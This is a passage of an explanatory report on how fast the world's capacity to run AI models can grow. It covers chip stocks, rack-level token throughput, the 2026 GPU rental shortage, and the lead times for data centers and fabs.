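# How quickly can the world's capacity to run AI models grow to meet new demand?

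## What is inference capacity, and what would it mean to absorb new demand?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Training, the long computation that creates the model, comes first and uses much the same chips. Every question to a chatbot and every step a coding agent takes is an inference job that runs on machines in a data center. Inference capacity is the most inference work those machines can process per second.

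The limit matters most when demand rises suddenly. Suppose a company releases a model that is far better than its predecessor at ordinary office work, and within a few weeks its users send ten times as many requests. The company can quickly copy the model onto more machines, but only if those machines exist, have electricity, and aren't already being used by somebody else.

### From the user to the chip and back

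A request begins as text on a phone or laptop. Software cuts the text into tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and the request travels over the internet to a data center. The distance hardly matters for a chatbot. By the arithmetic in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a signal needs about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs something like ten seconds to write a thousand words. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, and most public estimates of the world's stock of AI chips come from it.)

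Companies usually run their AI products in data centers that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it mostly from hyperscalers (the few companies that own very large cloud data centers) and partly from smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

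Inside the building, the request reaches a group of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google has TPUs and Amazon has Trainium. A large model does not fit on one chip, so operators spread it over several. Nvidia's current standard rack links 72 GPUs.

The chips then handle the request in two stages. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through both for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights (the numbers set during training). In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the request at once and store intermediate results for each. In the second, decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, fetching the weights from memory again for each new token. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a 72-chip rack needs a little under a millisecond to fetch them.

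Doing that for a single user would waste most of the rack's capacity. One pass over the weights can serve many users, so operators handle requests in batches. In theory, a rack takes about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user, and about 1.1 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 500 users at once. The finished tokens go back over the network and appear on the user's screen as text.

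### Why capacity has no single number

The natural unit of inference capacity is tokens per second, but the same rack can have wildly different capacities depending on the work.

Model size has the most obvious effect. Each weight that a model uses for a token requires one multiplication and one addition, and the chips must also read it from memory. A model that uses a tenth of the weights therefore needs roughly a tenth of that work.

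A given stock of chips produces far fewer tokens per second as context length, the number of tokens the model must take into account, increases. To generate each new token, the chips must reread stored results for all the tokens before it, and the computation needed to process a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length. Epoch AI estimates that the same stock of Nvidia chips can produce 20 billion output tokens per second for requests of 8,000 tokens but 500 million for requests of 128,000, a fortyfold drop for requests sixteen times as long. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), with colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that long, many-step agent jobs now dominate production inference traffic.

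Capacity also depends on how slow an answer users will accept. Bigger batches produce more tokens in total but slow each user's answer. In the benchmark data from SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip produces about 6,200 tokens per second at the slowest of three user speeds and about 670 at the fastest. On the same hardware, a provider that promises the fastest speed therefore has about a ninth of the capacity of one that offers the slowest.

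### How many chips there are, and how many are running

Tokens per second depend on many factors, so estimates of the world's stock measure computing power instead, usually in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100e.

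By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the total had tripled within the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier total of more than 15 million, close to the 16 million that Epoch AI now counts as sold by the end of September 2025. The number of physical chips sold also happens to be about 20 million, but those chips vary widely in computing power.

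After a chip is sold, manufacturers have to build it into a server, and a cloud company has to install the server in a data center with power and cooling before the chip can be used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that this takes between about six weeks and six months. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. Technical problems can also delay installations across the industry. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after the hardware had arrived.

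About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips took one quarter to install after sale, and about 12 million if they took two. The estimates differ this much because sales were growing so fast that the last three months made up a fifth of all capacity ever sold. The present evidence can't settle which is closer, since Epoch AI acknowledges that detailed data on installation delays are lacking. Using a single average delay may also mislead. If some chips wait a year in a warehouse while others go straight into service, more are running than the average would suggest.

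Either way, about 4 to 8 million H100e of chips had been made but were not yet in use at the end of 2025. They were due to add a quarter to two thirds to the capacity then running, without any new orders, though their buyers already had plans for them.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that, as of November 2026, computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would become roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e, a tenth of what the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

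H100e is a rough measure of inference capacity because it counts arithmetic and ignores memory, which often limits how quickly a chip can generate tokens. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e and the GB300 as about 2.5, but in the SemiAnalysis benchmark the GB300 produces between 12 and 19 times as many tokens per second as the H200, depending on the speed given to each user. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold while, according to Epoch AI, its capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold. Tracking H100e alone will therefore underestimate how fast the supply of tokens is growing.

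Companies often state their capacity in gigawatts, since electricity is what a site has to secure first. The conversion depends on the generation of chip. Using the power figures in Epoch AI's documentation, which include each chip's share of the surrounding computer equipment:

| Chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 750 |
| Google TPUs (fleet average) | about 1,000 |
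| Nvidia GB200 | about 1,200 |

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts and totaled about 1.74 million H100e, so a gigawatt powered around 900,000 H100e in a mixed fleet at that time. That number rises as newer chips replace older ones. At the same ratio, the 12 to 16 million H100e then running would have needed 13 to 18 gigawatts for the computers alone. Cooling and other overheads add to this, and it is not always clear whether announced figures include them.

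### What counts as absorbing demand

Absorbing new demand means serving the added requests at about the same price, speed and quality as before. The definition includes all three conditions because a provider that is short of chips can raise prices, slow its responses or lower their quality.

Most directly, the provider can ration service by capping how much each customer may send or putting new customers on a waiting list, which leaves some demand unserved. Raising the price also reduces demand, though less visibly, because the customers who value the answers least leave. Processing requests in larger batches lets the provider keep serving everyone, but more slowly, and the benchmark figures above show how much room there is to do this. The provider can also move users to a smaller model, which lowers the quality of the answers without reducing the number of requests served.

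If a shortage comes, Epoch AI expects a mixture of these, with rising prices for the best models and everyday users shifting to cheaper, smaller ones. It adds that models are becoming efficient so quickly that next year's small model may match today's best. Whether a move to smaller models counts as absorbing demand therefore depends on the standard of quality. Users who move to a smaller model lose quality compared with the best model of the time, but within months they may regain the quality they had when demand jumped. That earlier quality is the better standard for a question about infrastructure, since the standard set by the best model rises with every new release.

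The same proportional rise in demand is also harder to absorb for a larger company. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference in 2025, which suggests roughly 900,000 H100e by the end of that year. A tenfold rise in its requests, with nothing else changed, would have required about 8 million more. That is somewhere between half and two thirds of all the AI chips then running, so the shortage would have been a problem for the whole industry. A start-up with 10,000 H100e and the same tenfold rise would have needed 90,000 more, less than one percent of the total, and its problem would have been finding a cloud company with chips to rent.

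A case between these two occurred in early 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. Revenue is an imperfect proxy for requests, but a jump that large surely involved many more of them. The company found more chips, in part by agreeing to rent an entire data center of about 300,000 H100e from a competitor, xAI. Meanwhile, hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% across the industry, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. By the definition above, the world only partly absorbed the surge, because Anthropic could keep selling but others who rented chips paid more for them.

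How long absorption takes depends on whether demand jumps once or keeps growing. If supply and demand start in balance and capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, capacity catches up with a one-time overnight doubling of total demand in about nine months. That is a best case, because it assumes that all the new chips are free to meet the jump. In practice, much of the growth in capacity serves growth in demand that buyers already expected. If demand instead triples every year, capacity never catches up, and after five years demand is twice what the chips can serve.

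Capacity itself grows only as fast as the slowest of several layers:

- **Chips:** One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains.
- **Memory:** Those chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron and was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.
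- **Buildings:** A 72-chip rack draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary one, so it needs a data center with liquid cooling, and a very large site such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years to build.
- **Power:** Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States alone to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, the upper figure being about 5% of the country's average generating capacity.
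- **Money:** The Abilene site will cost about $32 billion, and a June 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had the capital spending of five hyperscalers on course to overtake the cash from their operations within months.

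## How much can today's chips serve, and is demand outrunning them?

In May 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of the world's inference capacity. It calculated the speed of a single rack of chips from the time the rack needs to process one batch of requests, corrected that figure against benchmarks, and multiplied it by the number of racks sold. The result is in tokens per second, so it can be compared with counts of the tokens people actually use.

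An estimate of how much today's chips can serve must specify a model, request size and speed. The designs of the leading closed models are mostly secret, so this estimate uses Kimi K2.6, then the most capable openly available model on Epoch AI's own index. The chips are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, from its Blackwell generation. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025. Each user must get at least 35 tokens per second, about what Kimi's developer and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered at the time.

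Every request produces 1,000 tokens of output, but the input comes in three sizes. An 8,000-token input represents ordinary use and is a little longer than the 6,000-token average that the model marketplace OpenRouter found in 100 trillion tokens of real traffic. A 25,000-token input is typical of a coding agent's request, and a 128,000-token input represents a long agent session.

### One rack, step by step

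At each stage of a request, the chips do arithmetic and move data. They can do both at once, and one usually takes far longer than the other, so Epoch AI treats the longer of the two times as the time for the whole stage.

A 72-chip GB200 rack running Kimi needs about 1 millisecond to prefill each user's 8,000-token prompt. Kimi uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, that makes 64 billion operations per token and 512 trillion for the whole prompt. The rack can perform up to 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and at that rate the prompt takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, accounts for the rest.

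Moving the data takes much less time. The rack reads the weights once for the whole batch, in just under 0.9 milliseconds. It then writes 280 megabytes of stored results for each user, which takes half a microsecond per user. For a batch of 500 users, the arithmetic takes about 500 milliseconds and the data movement little more than 1, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

In decode, by contrast, memory bandwidth limits the speed. Fetching the weights 1,000 times, once for each token of the answer, takes 868 milliseconds in total. Rereading the stored results adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user, and the arithmetic takes at most about 0.5 milliseconds per user. For 500 users, the rack therefore spends 1.1 seconds moving data and at most about a quarter of a second calculating.

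So the memory is mostly idle during prefill, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode. Operators exploit this with a technique called chunked prefill: while the rack writes the answers for one batch, it uses its spare arithmetic to read the prompts of the next. The time for a full cycle is then the larger of the total compute time and the total data-movement time. For *B* users, in milliseconds:

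*cycle time* = the larger of 1.5 × *B* and 869 + 0.5 × *B*

Each cycle produces 1,000 tokens for every user, which gives the following theoretical figures:

| Users served at once | Cycle time (seconds) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 110,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 1.12 | 450,000 | 890 |
| 869 | 1.30 | 670,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 670,000 | 330 |

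The rack can process up to about 870 users' requests in one batch with little slowdown. Beyond that, its arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding users slows everyone's answers without increasing total output. Longer requests reach this point much earlier, at about 130 users when the input is 25,000 tokens.

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass over its weights. Good implementations triple decode speed at a given batch size. Prefill doesn't get faster, so the rack's total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. This gain lasts only while memory is the bottleneck, because speculative decoding doesn't raise the limit set by how fast the chips can do arithmetic.

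### Correcting the theory

Real racks fall short of these figures because the formula leaves out the time chips spend sending data to one another and assumes perfect software. To correct for this, Epoch AI added three adjustable numbers and fitted them to 111 benchmark runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference tests. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each token has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds.

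These corrections matter most for small batches. With 100 users and no speculative decoding, the fixed delay alone adds five seconds to a cycle that should take less than one second. In a full batch, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, nearly all of the correction comes from the 65% factor. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a GB200 rack's rate drops from a theoretical figure of a little over 600,000 tokens per second to about 400,000.

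That figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest benchmark runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. The uncorrected formula overshot the benchmark results fivefold on average, though by less at higher throughput. I would treat 400,000 as accurate to within about a factor of two, which is enough for the comparisons below.

### From one rack to the world's supply

At 400,000 tokens per second each, the 27,000 GB200 racks sold by the end of 2025 would produce about 11 billion tokens per second. The 21,000 GB300 racks, which each have 50% more arithmetic power, would produce roughly the same total. The table below shows Epoch AI's rounded output figures, and its last column adds the input tokens the same chips would have to process.

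| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | about 160 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | about 65 billion |

Shared equally, the output would be between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on earth. The lower figure is about the length of a novel.

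The fortyfold gap between the top and bottom rows arises partly because the output column doesn't count input tokens. Each request in the bottom row has 128,000 tokens of input, so the rack must process sixteen times as much input as in the top row for the same 1,000 tokens of output. The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes mainly from attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the length. If we count input tokens too, capacity falls less than threefold from the top row to the bottom.

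The long-context figure may also be too low for real agents. The calculation assumes that every request is a single exchange and that the rack processes the entire input from scratch. But an agent sends much of the same text at each step of a task, and providers can store the results of processing that text and reuse them in the next step.

These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest came from Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, older Nvidia GPUs and other chips. Including them would raise the totals, but probably to less than the 2.5 times that computing power alone would suggest, because older GPUs produce fewer tokens for the same amount of arithmetic.

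Other adjustments lower the estimate. Companies also need chips for training and research, and OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for inference in 2025. Some of the racks sold by the end of that year had not yet been installed. The leading closed models are also probably larger than Kimi. GPT-5.5's price per output token was 7.5 times Kimi's, and Epoch AI guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price was profit margin, while Kimi sold at close to cost. If so, the same racks would produce about a quarter as many GPT-5.5 tokens as Kimi tokens.

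### How many tokens people use

Google is probably the largest producer of tokens, mainly because it adds AI summaries to search results. It reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products, a figure that very likely includes both input and output. If its requests have eight input tokens for every output token, it produces about 130 million output tokens per second. That is less than 1% of what the Blackwell chips could produce at short context, even if Google answered every search with a trillion-weight model.

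Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that puts the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Epoch AI compares this with the output column above and concludes that the chips could have served all of it at short and medium context. If the estimate includes input tokens, as Google's figure very likely does, that comparison understates the spare capacity. The estimate should then be compared with the last column, where 5 billion is 3% to 8% of capacity.

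The adjustments above could remove much of the spare capacity that such a low share implies. If all traffic had long contexts, half of the chips did inference, and the average model needed as much computing power per token as GPT-5.5, capacity would be about 8 billion tokens per second. Demand averages 5 billion over day and night and is higher at busy hours. These assumptions are pessimistic, since much of the traffic consists of short requests to small models, and the other 60% of the world's computing power would add capacity. Still, the result shows that we can't tell from token counts alone whether chips were scarce.

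The other approach is to estimate demand if many more people used AI as heavily as its keenest users, the most obvious of whom are software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens a day from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi.

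The world has about 30 million software engineers, although estimates range from 20 to 50 million. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 47% of developers said they used AI daily. If 47% of all engineers, or about 14 million people, used AI as intensely as people at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

The top of that range is unlikely, because it assumes that 14 million people would each use as much every day as a spending limit allows some engineers at one very rich company. The bottom is based on actual use, averaged over all of Meta's staff, and is probably the better guide to wider adoption.

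Epoch AI notes that the chips would struggle to serve all this potential demand at 128,000 tokens of context, where capacity is 500 million output tokens per second. But the demand figures assume requests with 25,000 tokens of input. If the same total traffic came in requests of 128,000 tokens, output would fall to about a fifth, and demand would range from roughly 40 to 800 million output tokens per second. The chips could then serve engineers who worked like Meta's staff many times over, but not engineers who all spent Apple's maximum.

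### Tenfold demand against threefold supply

The case for a coming shortage depends more on growth rates than on these levels. The total arithmetic power of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4-fold a year, and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower of the two must eventually limit inference capacity, so Epoch AI expects capacity for a fixed model and context length to grow 3.4-fold a year. Google's token count and the estimate for all providers had both been growing about tenfold a year. If supply and demand kept growing at these rates, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple every year, and even a large surplus would soon disappear.

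Epoch AI later measured growth for the year to November 2026. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which is below the 3.4-fold trend, and capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, which is above it. Both are far below tenfold.

The tenfold figure is the weaker of the two, because it doesn't measure demand for a fixed model at a fixed price. As Epoch AI acknowledges, nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens, or how much of the growth came from small models. Prices also fell over the period, and some of the extra use must be a response to cheaper tokens. At launch, GPT-4o cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as GPT-4.

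The difference matters because a token from a small model takes much less hardware to produce. If the average token needed a third as much computing as it did a year earlier, tenfold growth in tokens would require only about 3.3 times as much computing, and supply would roughly keep pace. Longer contexts have the opposite effect, because the model has to process more input for each output token. One can't convert a count of tokens into demand for chips without knowing how these two trends balance.

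Supply is also uncertain. The 3.4-fold rate is extrapolated from a recent trend in chip sales and chip design, and supply will grow more slowly if buyers can't install and power all the chips they buy.

Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was likely near, if it had not already begun, particularly for agent work with long contexts. The rest of 2026 will be a fair test of that conclusion and of the prediction that the best models would become more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller ones.

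### The shortage of early 2026

Chip rental prices are a more direct sign of scarcity than token counts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most of the industry had expected the H100, which dates from 2022, to get cheaper. When chips are plentiful, older ones should fall in price as newer ones arrive, because the newer ones produce more tokens for the money.

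One-year contracts are a good place to look for a shortage because their prices respond fastest when supply tightens. They attract smaller customers and the overflow from large ones. The big AI companies mostly lock in their capacity for four or five years. Providers of hourly rentals set a fixed price and seldom change it, so a shortage in that market first appears as a lack of available chips. SemiAnalysis compiles its index from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers.

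GPUs were harder to get than the prices suggest. Hourly rentals had sold out for every type of GPU. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left, and most said that no chips of that generation were coming off contract. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. A new customer in the spring of 2026 could therefore expect to wait about five months, whatever its budget, unless it could persuade someone else to give up chips.

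Demand caused only part of the shortage. Memory prices had shot up over the winter, and server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. In response, some cloud firms delayed or abandoned installations that would have added supply. SemiAnalysis also does business in this market, advising firms on both sides and helping AI companies find GPUs to rent. That work is also why it sees contract prices that never become public.

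The shortage also affected AI companies' customers. Anthropic reduced its users' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that the company was short of capacity at the peak but had some to spare at night. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that by May, developers saw rate limits and blocks on third-party tools as signs of a shortage.

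In *is the ai compute crunch here*, the software developer Martin Alderson draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's outages. He cites a status page showing that the Claude website worked normally 98.92% of the time over 30 days, so it had problems for almost eight hours. This is weaker evidence than the quotas, because software faults also cause outages, and a fast-growing company is likely to have many such faults.

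### Prices through the autumn

The new capacity due in late summer did not bring rents down at first. In the month to 7 September, the hourly rent of an H100 on the trading platform Ornn rose 22%, from $2.69 to $3.28. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the rise to companies that could not get enough newer chips and turned to old ones. However, the price swung between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within those 30 days.

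In October, buyers were paying a large premium for capacity they could use soon. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data center companies earn per megawatt of AI capacity under contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave disclosed about $40 million a year for contracts of three to six months. Three-year contracts at IREN, another data center company, earned just over $20 million a year, and five-year contracts at several companies earned between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year.

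A short contract thus cost two to four times as much per year as a long one. Some of the gap is the ordinary price of flexibility, and some of the long contracts may have been signed before the shortage. But a gap that large also suggests that owners did not expect such high rents to last five years. If they had, they would have had little reason to accept so much less for certainty.

GPU rents started to fall in November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a story by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, gives Ornn's prices for 23 November and their percentage falls from the autumn highs. The table compares these prices with the September prices from 정. The highs are calculated from the percentage falls.

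| Chip | 7 September | Autumn high | 23 November | Fall from high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | about $7.80 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $6.75 | about $9.90 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | not given | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |

Rents had fallen from a very high peak by late November. If both stories quote the same index, rents were still 43% higher for the H200 and 34% higher for the B200 than in early September, which was already considered a time of shortage.

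SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, Google and many smaller customers, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis client note summarized in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The new price is about what its largest customers pay, so the premium that small customers had paid because they could not find chips elsewhere had almost disappeared. A few weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had found that rents were still rising.

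According to the same note, Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. In the spring, the big AI companies had been renewing their leases on old chips, which kept those chips off the market. Anthropic may have newer chips to replace these, in which case its decision would be weak evidence about its total demand, but the GPUs would still become available to others.

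SpaceX has particular reasons to cut prices early. Most of its leases are short, and it plans to install many next-generation chips in 2027, according to SpaceX资讯. Elon Musk, its chief executive, replied that its average GPU rental price was rising. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises as Smaller Deployments Get* (2026), he says that clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the two accounts are compatible. A shortage can end for a start-up that needs a few hundred GPUs but continue for a company that needs tens of thousands in one place.

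Signs of slack also appeared beyond SpaceX. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had appeared within weeks. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* drew on GPU rental brokers and examined whether some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed. Customers had also sublet parts of their clusters in the spring, but then anyone with spare chips could set their own price.

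New supply explains part of the change, since a great deal of capacity came online during the year, but demand changed too. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made token prices plunge in 2026, even as GPU rents rose over the year as a whole. Lower prices led people to use far more tokens, but growth in spending on AI slowed sharply, which token counts don't show.

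This supports only half of what Epoch AI predicted in May. Customers did move to cheaper models, but a price war between the two leading companies suggests that tokens from the largest models were not becoming scarce. The price war does not prove that chips were plentiful, though, because companies fighting for market share may sell below cost, and Phillips believes the industry is doing so.

Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the slowdown was sharpest among the businesses that use AI the most. In April SemiAnalysis had argued that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. By November the heaviest users were still using AI but saving money by giving more of the work to cheaper models.

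## Where does the estimate of a few years come from?

The estimate that the world needs "a few years" to absorb a large rise in AI demand has no obvious source. Epoch AI came closest to stating it outright in a 2025 essay on why the growth of AI computing might slow down, writing that large data centers and extra chip factories "take multiple years to execute". But the essay is about all the hardware an AI company needs and doesn't consider a sudden surge of users.

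Two rough calculations also give an estimate of a few years. One extrapolates past growth in capacity to the required level. The other adds up the time it takes to order, build and switch on new hardware.

### Extending the growth trend

Suppose supply and demand are in balance, and demand then jumps to *k* times its old level and stays there. Capacity that grows *g*-fold a year reaches *g*ᵗ times its starting size after *t* years, so it catches up when *g*ᵗ = *k*. Solving for *t* gives the number of years:

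*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to three of Epoch AI's growth rates: 2.6 for the world's AI computing power in the year to November 2026, 3.4 for the longer trend in inference capacity, and 4.6 for agent work in the year to November 2026.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Twofold jump | Tenfold jump | Hundredfold jump | Thousandfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
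| 2.6-fold | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 4.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 3.4-fold | 0.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 4.6-fold | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |

A hundredfold increase takes only twice as long as a tenfold one, because capacity compounds. At all three rates, any increase from fivefold to a hundredfold takes one to five years, which is probably why "a few years" sounds right for increases of such different sizes.

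The formula is less reliable for larger increases. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would take almost six years, which is longer than the trend has lasted.

It would also take an implausible amount of money. Epoch AI expects the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and hyperscalers have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. If total spending grew that fast, it would reach about $2.7 trillion a year by the end of a tenfold rise at the 3.4-fold rate, about $7 trillion by the end of a hundredfold rise, and $20 trillion, close to a fifth of current world output, by the end of a thousandfold rise. Even that may be too low, since Epoch AI thinks 70% growth in spending buys only two- to threefold growth in computing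 capacity.

In November 2025, Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure team, nevertheless told employees that serving capacity would have to double every six months and grow a thousandfold within four to five years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity*. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, which gives a factor of 1,024 after five years but only 256 after four. Google would have to double its capacity about every five months to reach the thousandfold target in four years.

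Google's target of fourfold growth a year is close to the 3.4-fold trend in chip sales, but it doesn't confirm that trend. The Decoder reports that Vahdat's slide outlined how Google could reach the target without using much more energy or money, whereas the trend depends on using far more of both.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power per watt of OpenAI's fleet rose by about a third a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If better chips gave Google the same rate of improvement for five years, it would get four times as much computing power from the same electricity. The remaining factor of 250 would have to come from better models, better software and chips particularly suited to inference.

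A Google spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company was relying on efficiency "in addition to new investments", so it probably expects to use more electricity. Still, the target combines hardware and efficiency, so it doesn't measure how fast anyone can install chips. Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, thought Google could probably keep doubling on schedule. In his view, the bottleneck was power, cooling, networking and the time it takes to build data centers.

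### Adding up lead times

The second calculation starts from that building time. Lead time runs from the decision to add capacity to the day it serves users, and Epoch AI estimated it for a single AI company at different levels of spending on computing power:

| What the company has to do | Spending | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
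| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a fab (a chip factory) | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Renting chips takes almost no time if a provider has some to spare. Google Cloud, for example, let customers reserve chips between six hours and three days ahead. When no provider has spare chips, a customer must wait for someone else's data center to open. In the spring of 2026, that wait was about five months.

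Companies that need tens of thousands of chips often buy them, and negotiation and delivery take about half a year. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to a research cluster. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips usually needs a new building too. xAI finished its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but Epoch AI considers one to two years more typical.

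At the largest scale, existing fabs can't make enough chips. The equipment to upgrade a fab comes largely from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Installing it and reducing the share of faulty chips brings the total to about two years. A new fab takes around three years to build, plus time for permits and preparation.

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI therefore proposes a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. The rule is loose, since a fab upgrade takes no longer than a very large data center. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI puts the added time at eight months, with four months as a plausible alternative.

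The table is about one company, which can often skip the long waits by renting what somebody else has already built. The world as a whole can't do that, and its yearly spending on AI is already well above the table's highest figure. The rows for very large data centers and fabs are therefore the most relevant to a worldwide jump in demand. They list times of two to five years, which matches the usual estimate of "a few years."

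The lead time for new capacity depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. S&P Global gives typical times of one to two years for a data center's permits and 12 to 14 months for its construction, which add up to between two and a little over three years. Epoch AI's estimate is only one to two years. The difference may partly reflect when each estimate starts, since developers can apply for permits before they have the funding. Separate projects can also run at the same time. If a data center takes two years, a power plant three and a fab upgrade two, all of them would be finished in three years if they started together, compared with seven if they were done in sequence.

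### Why the two calculations give similar answers

Growth in any one year comes mostly from earlier orders. Lead times are one to two years, so developers committed in 2024 or 2025 to most of the data centers that opened in late 2026, expecting demand to grow.

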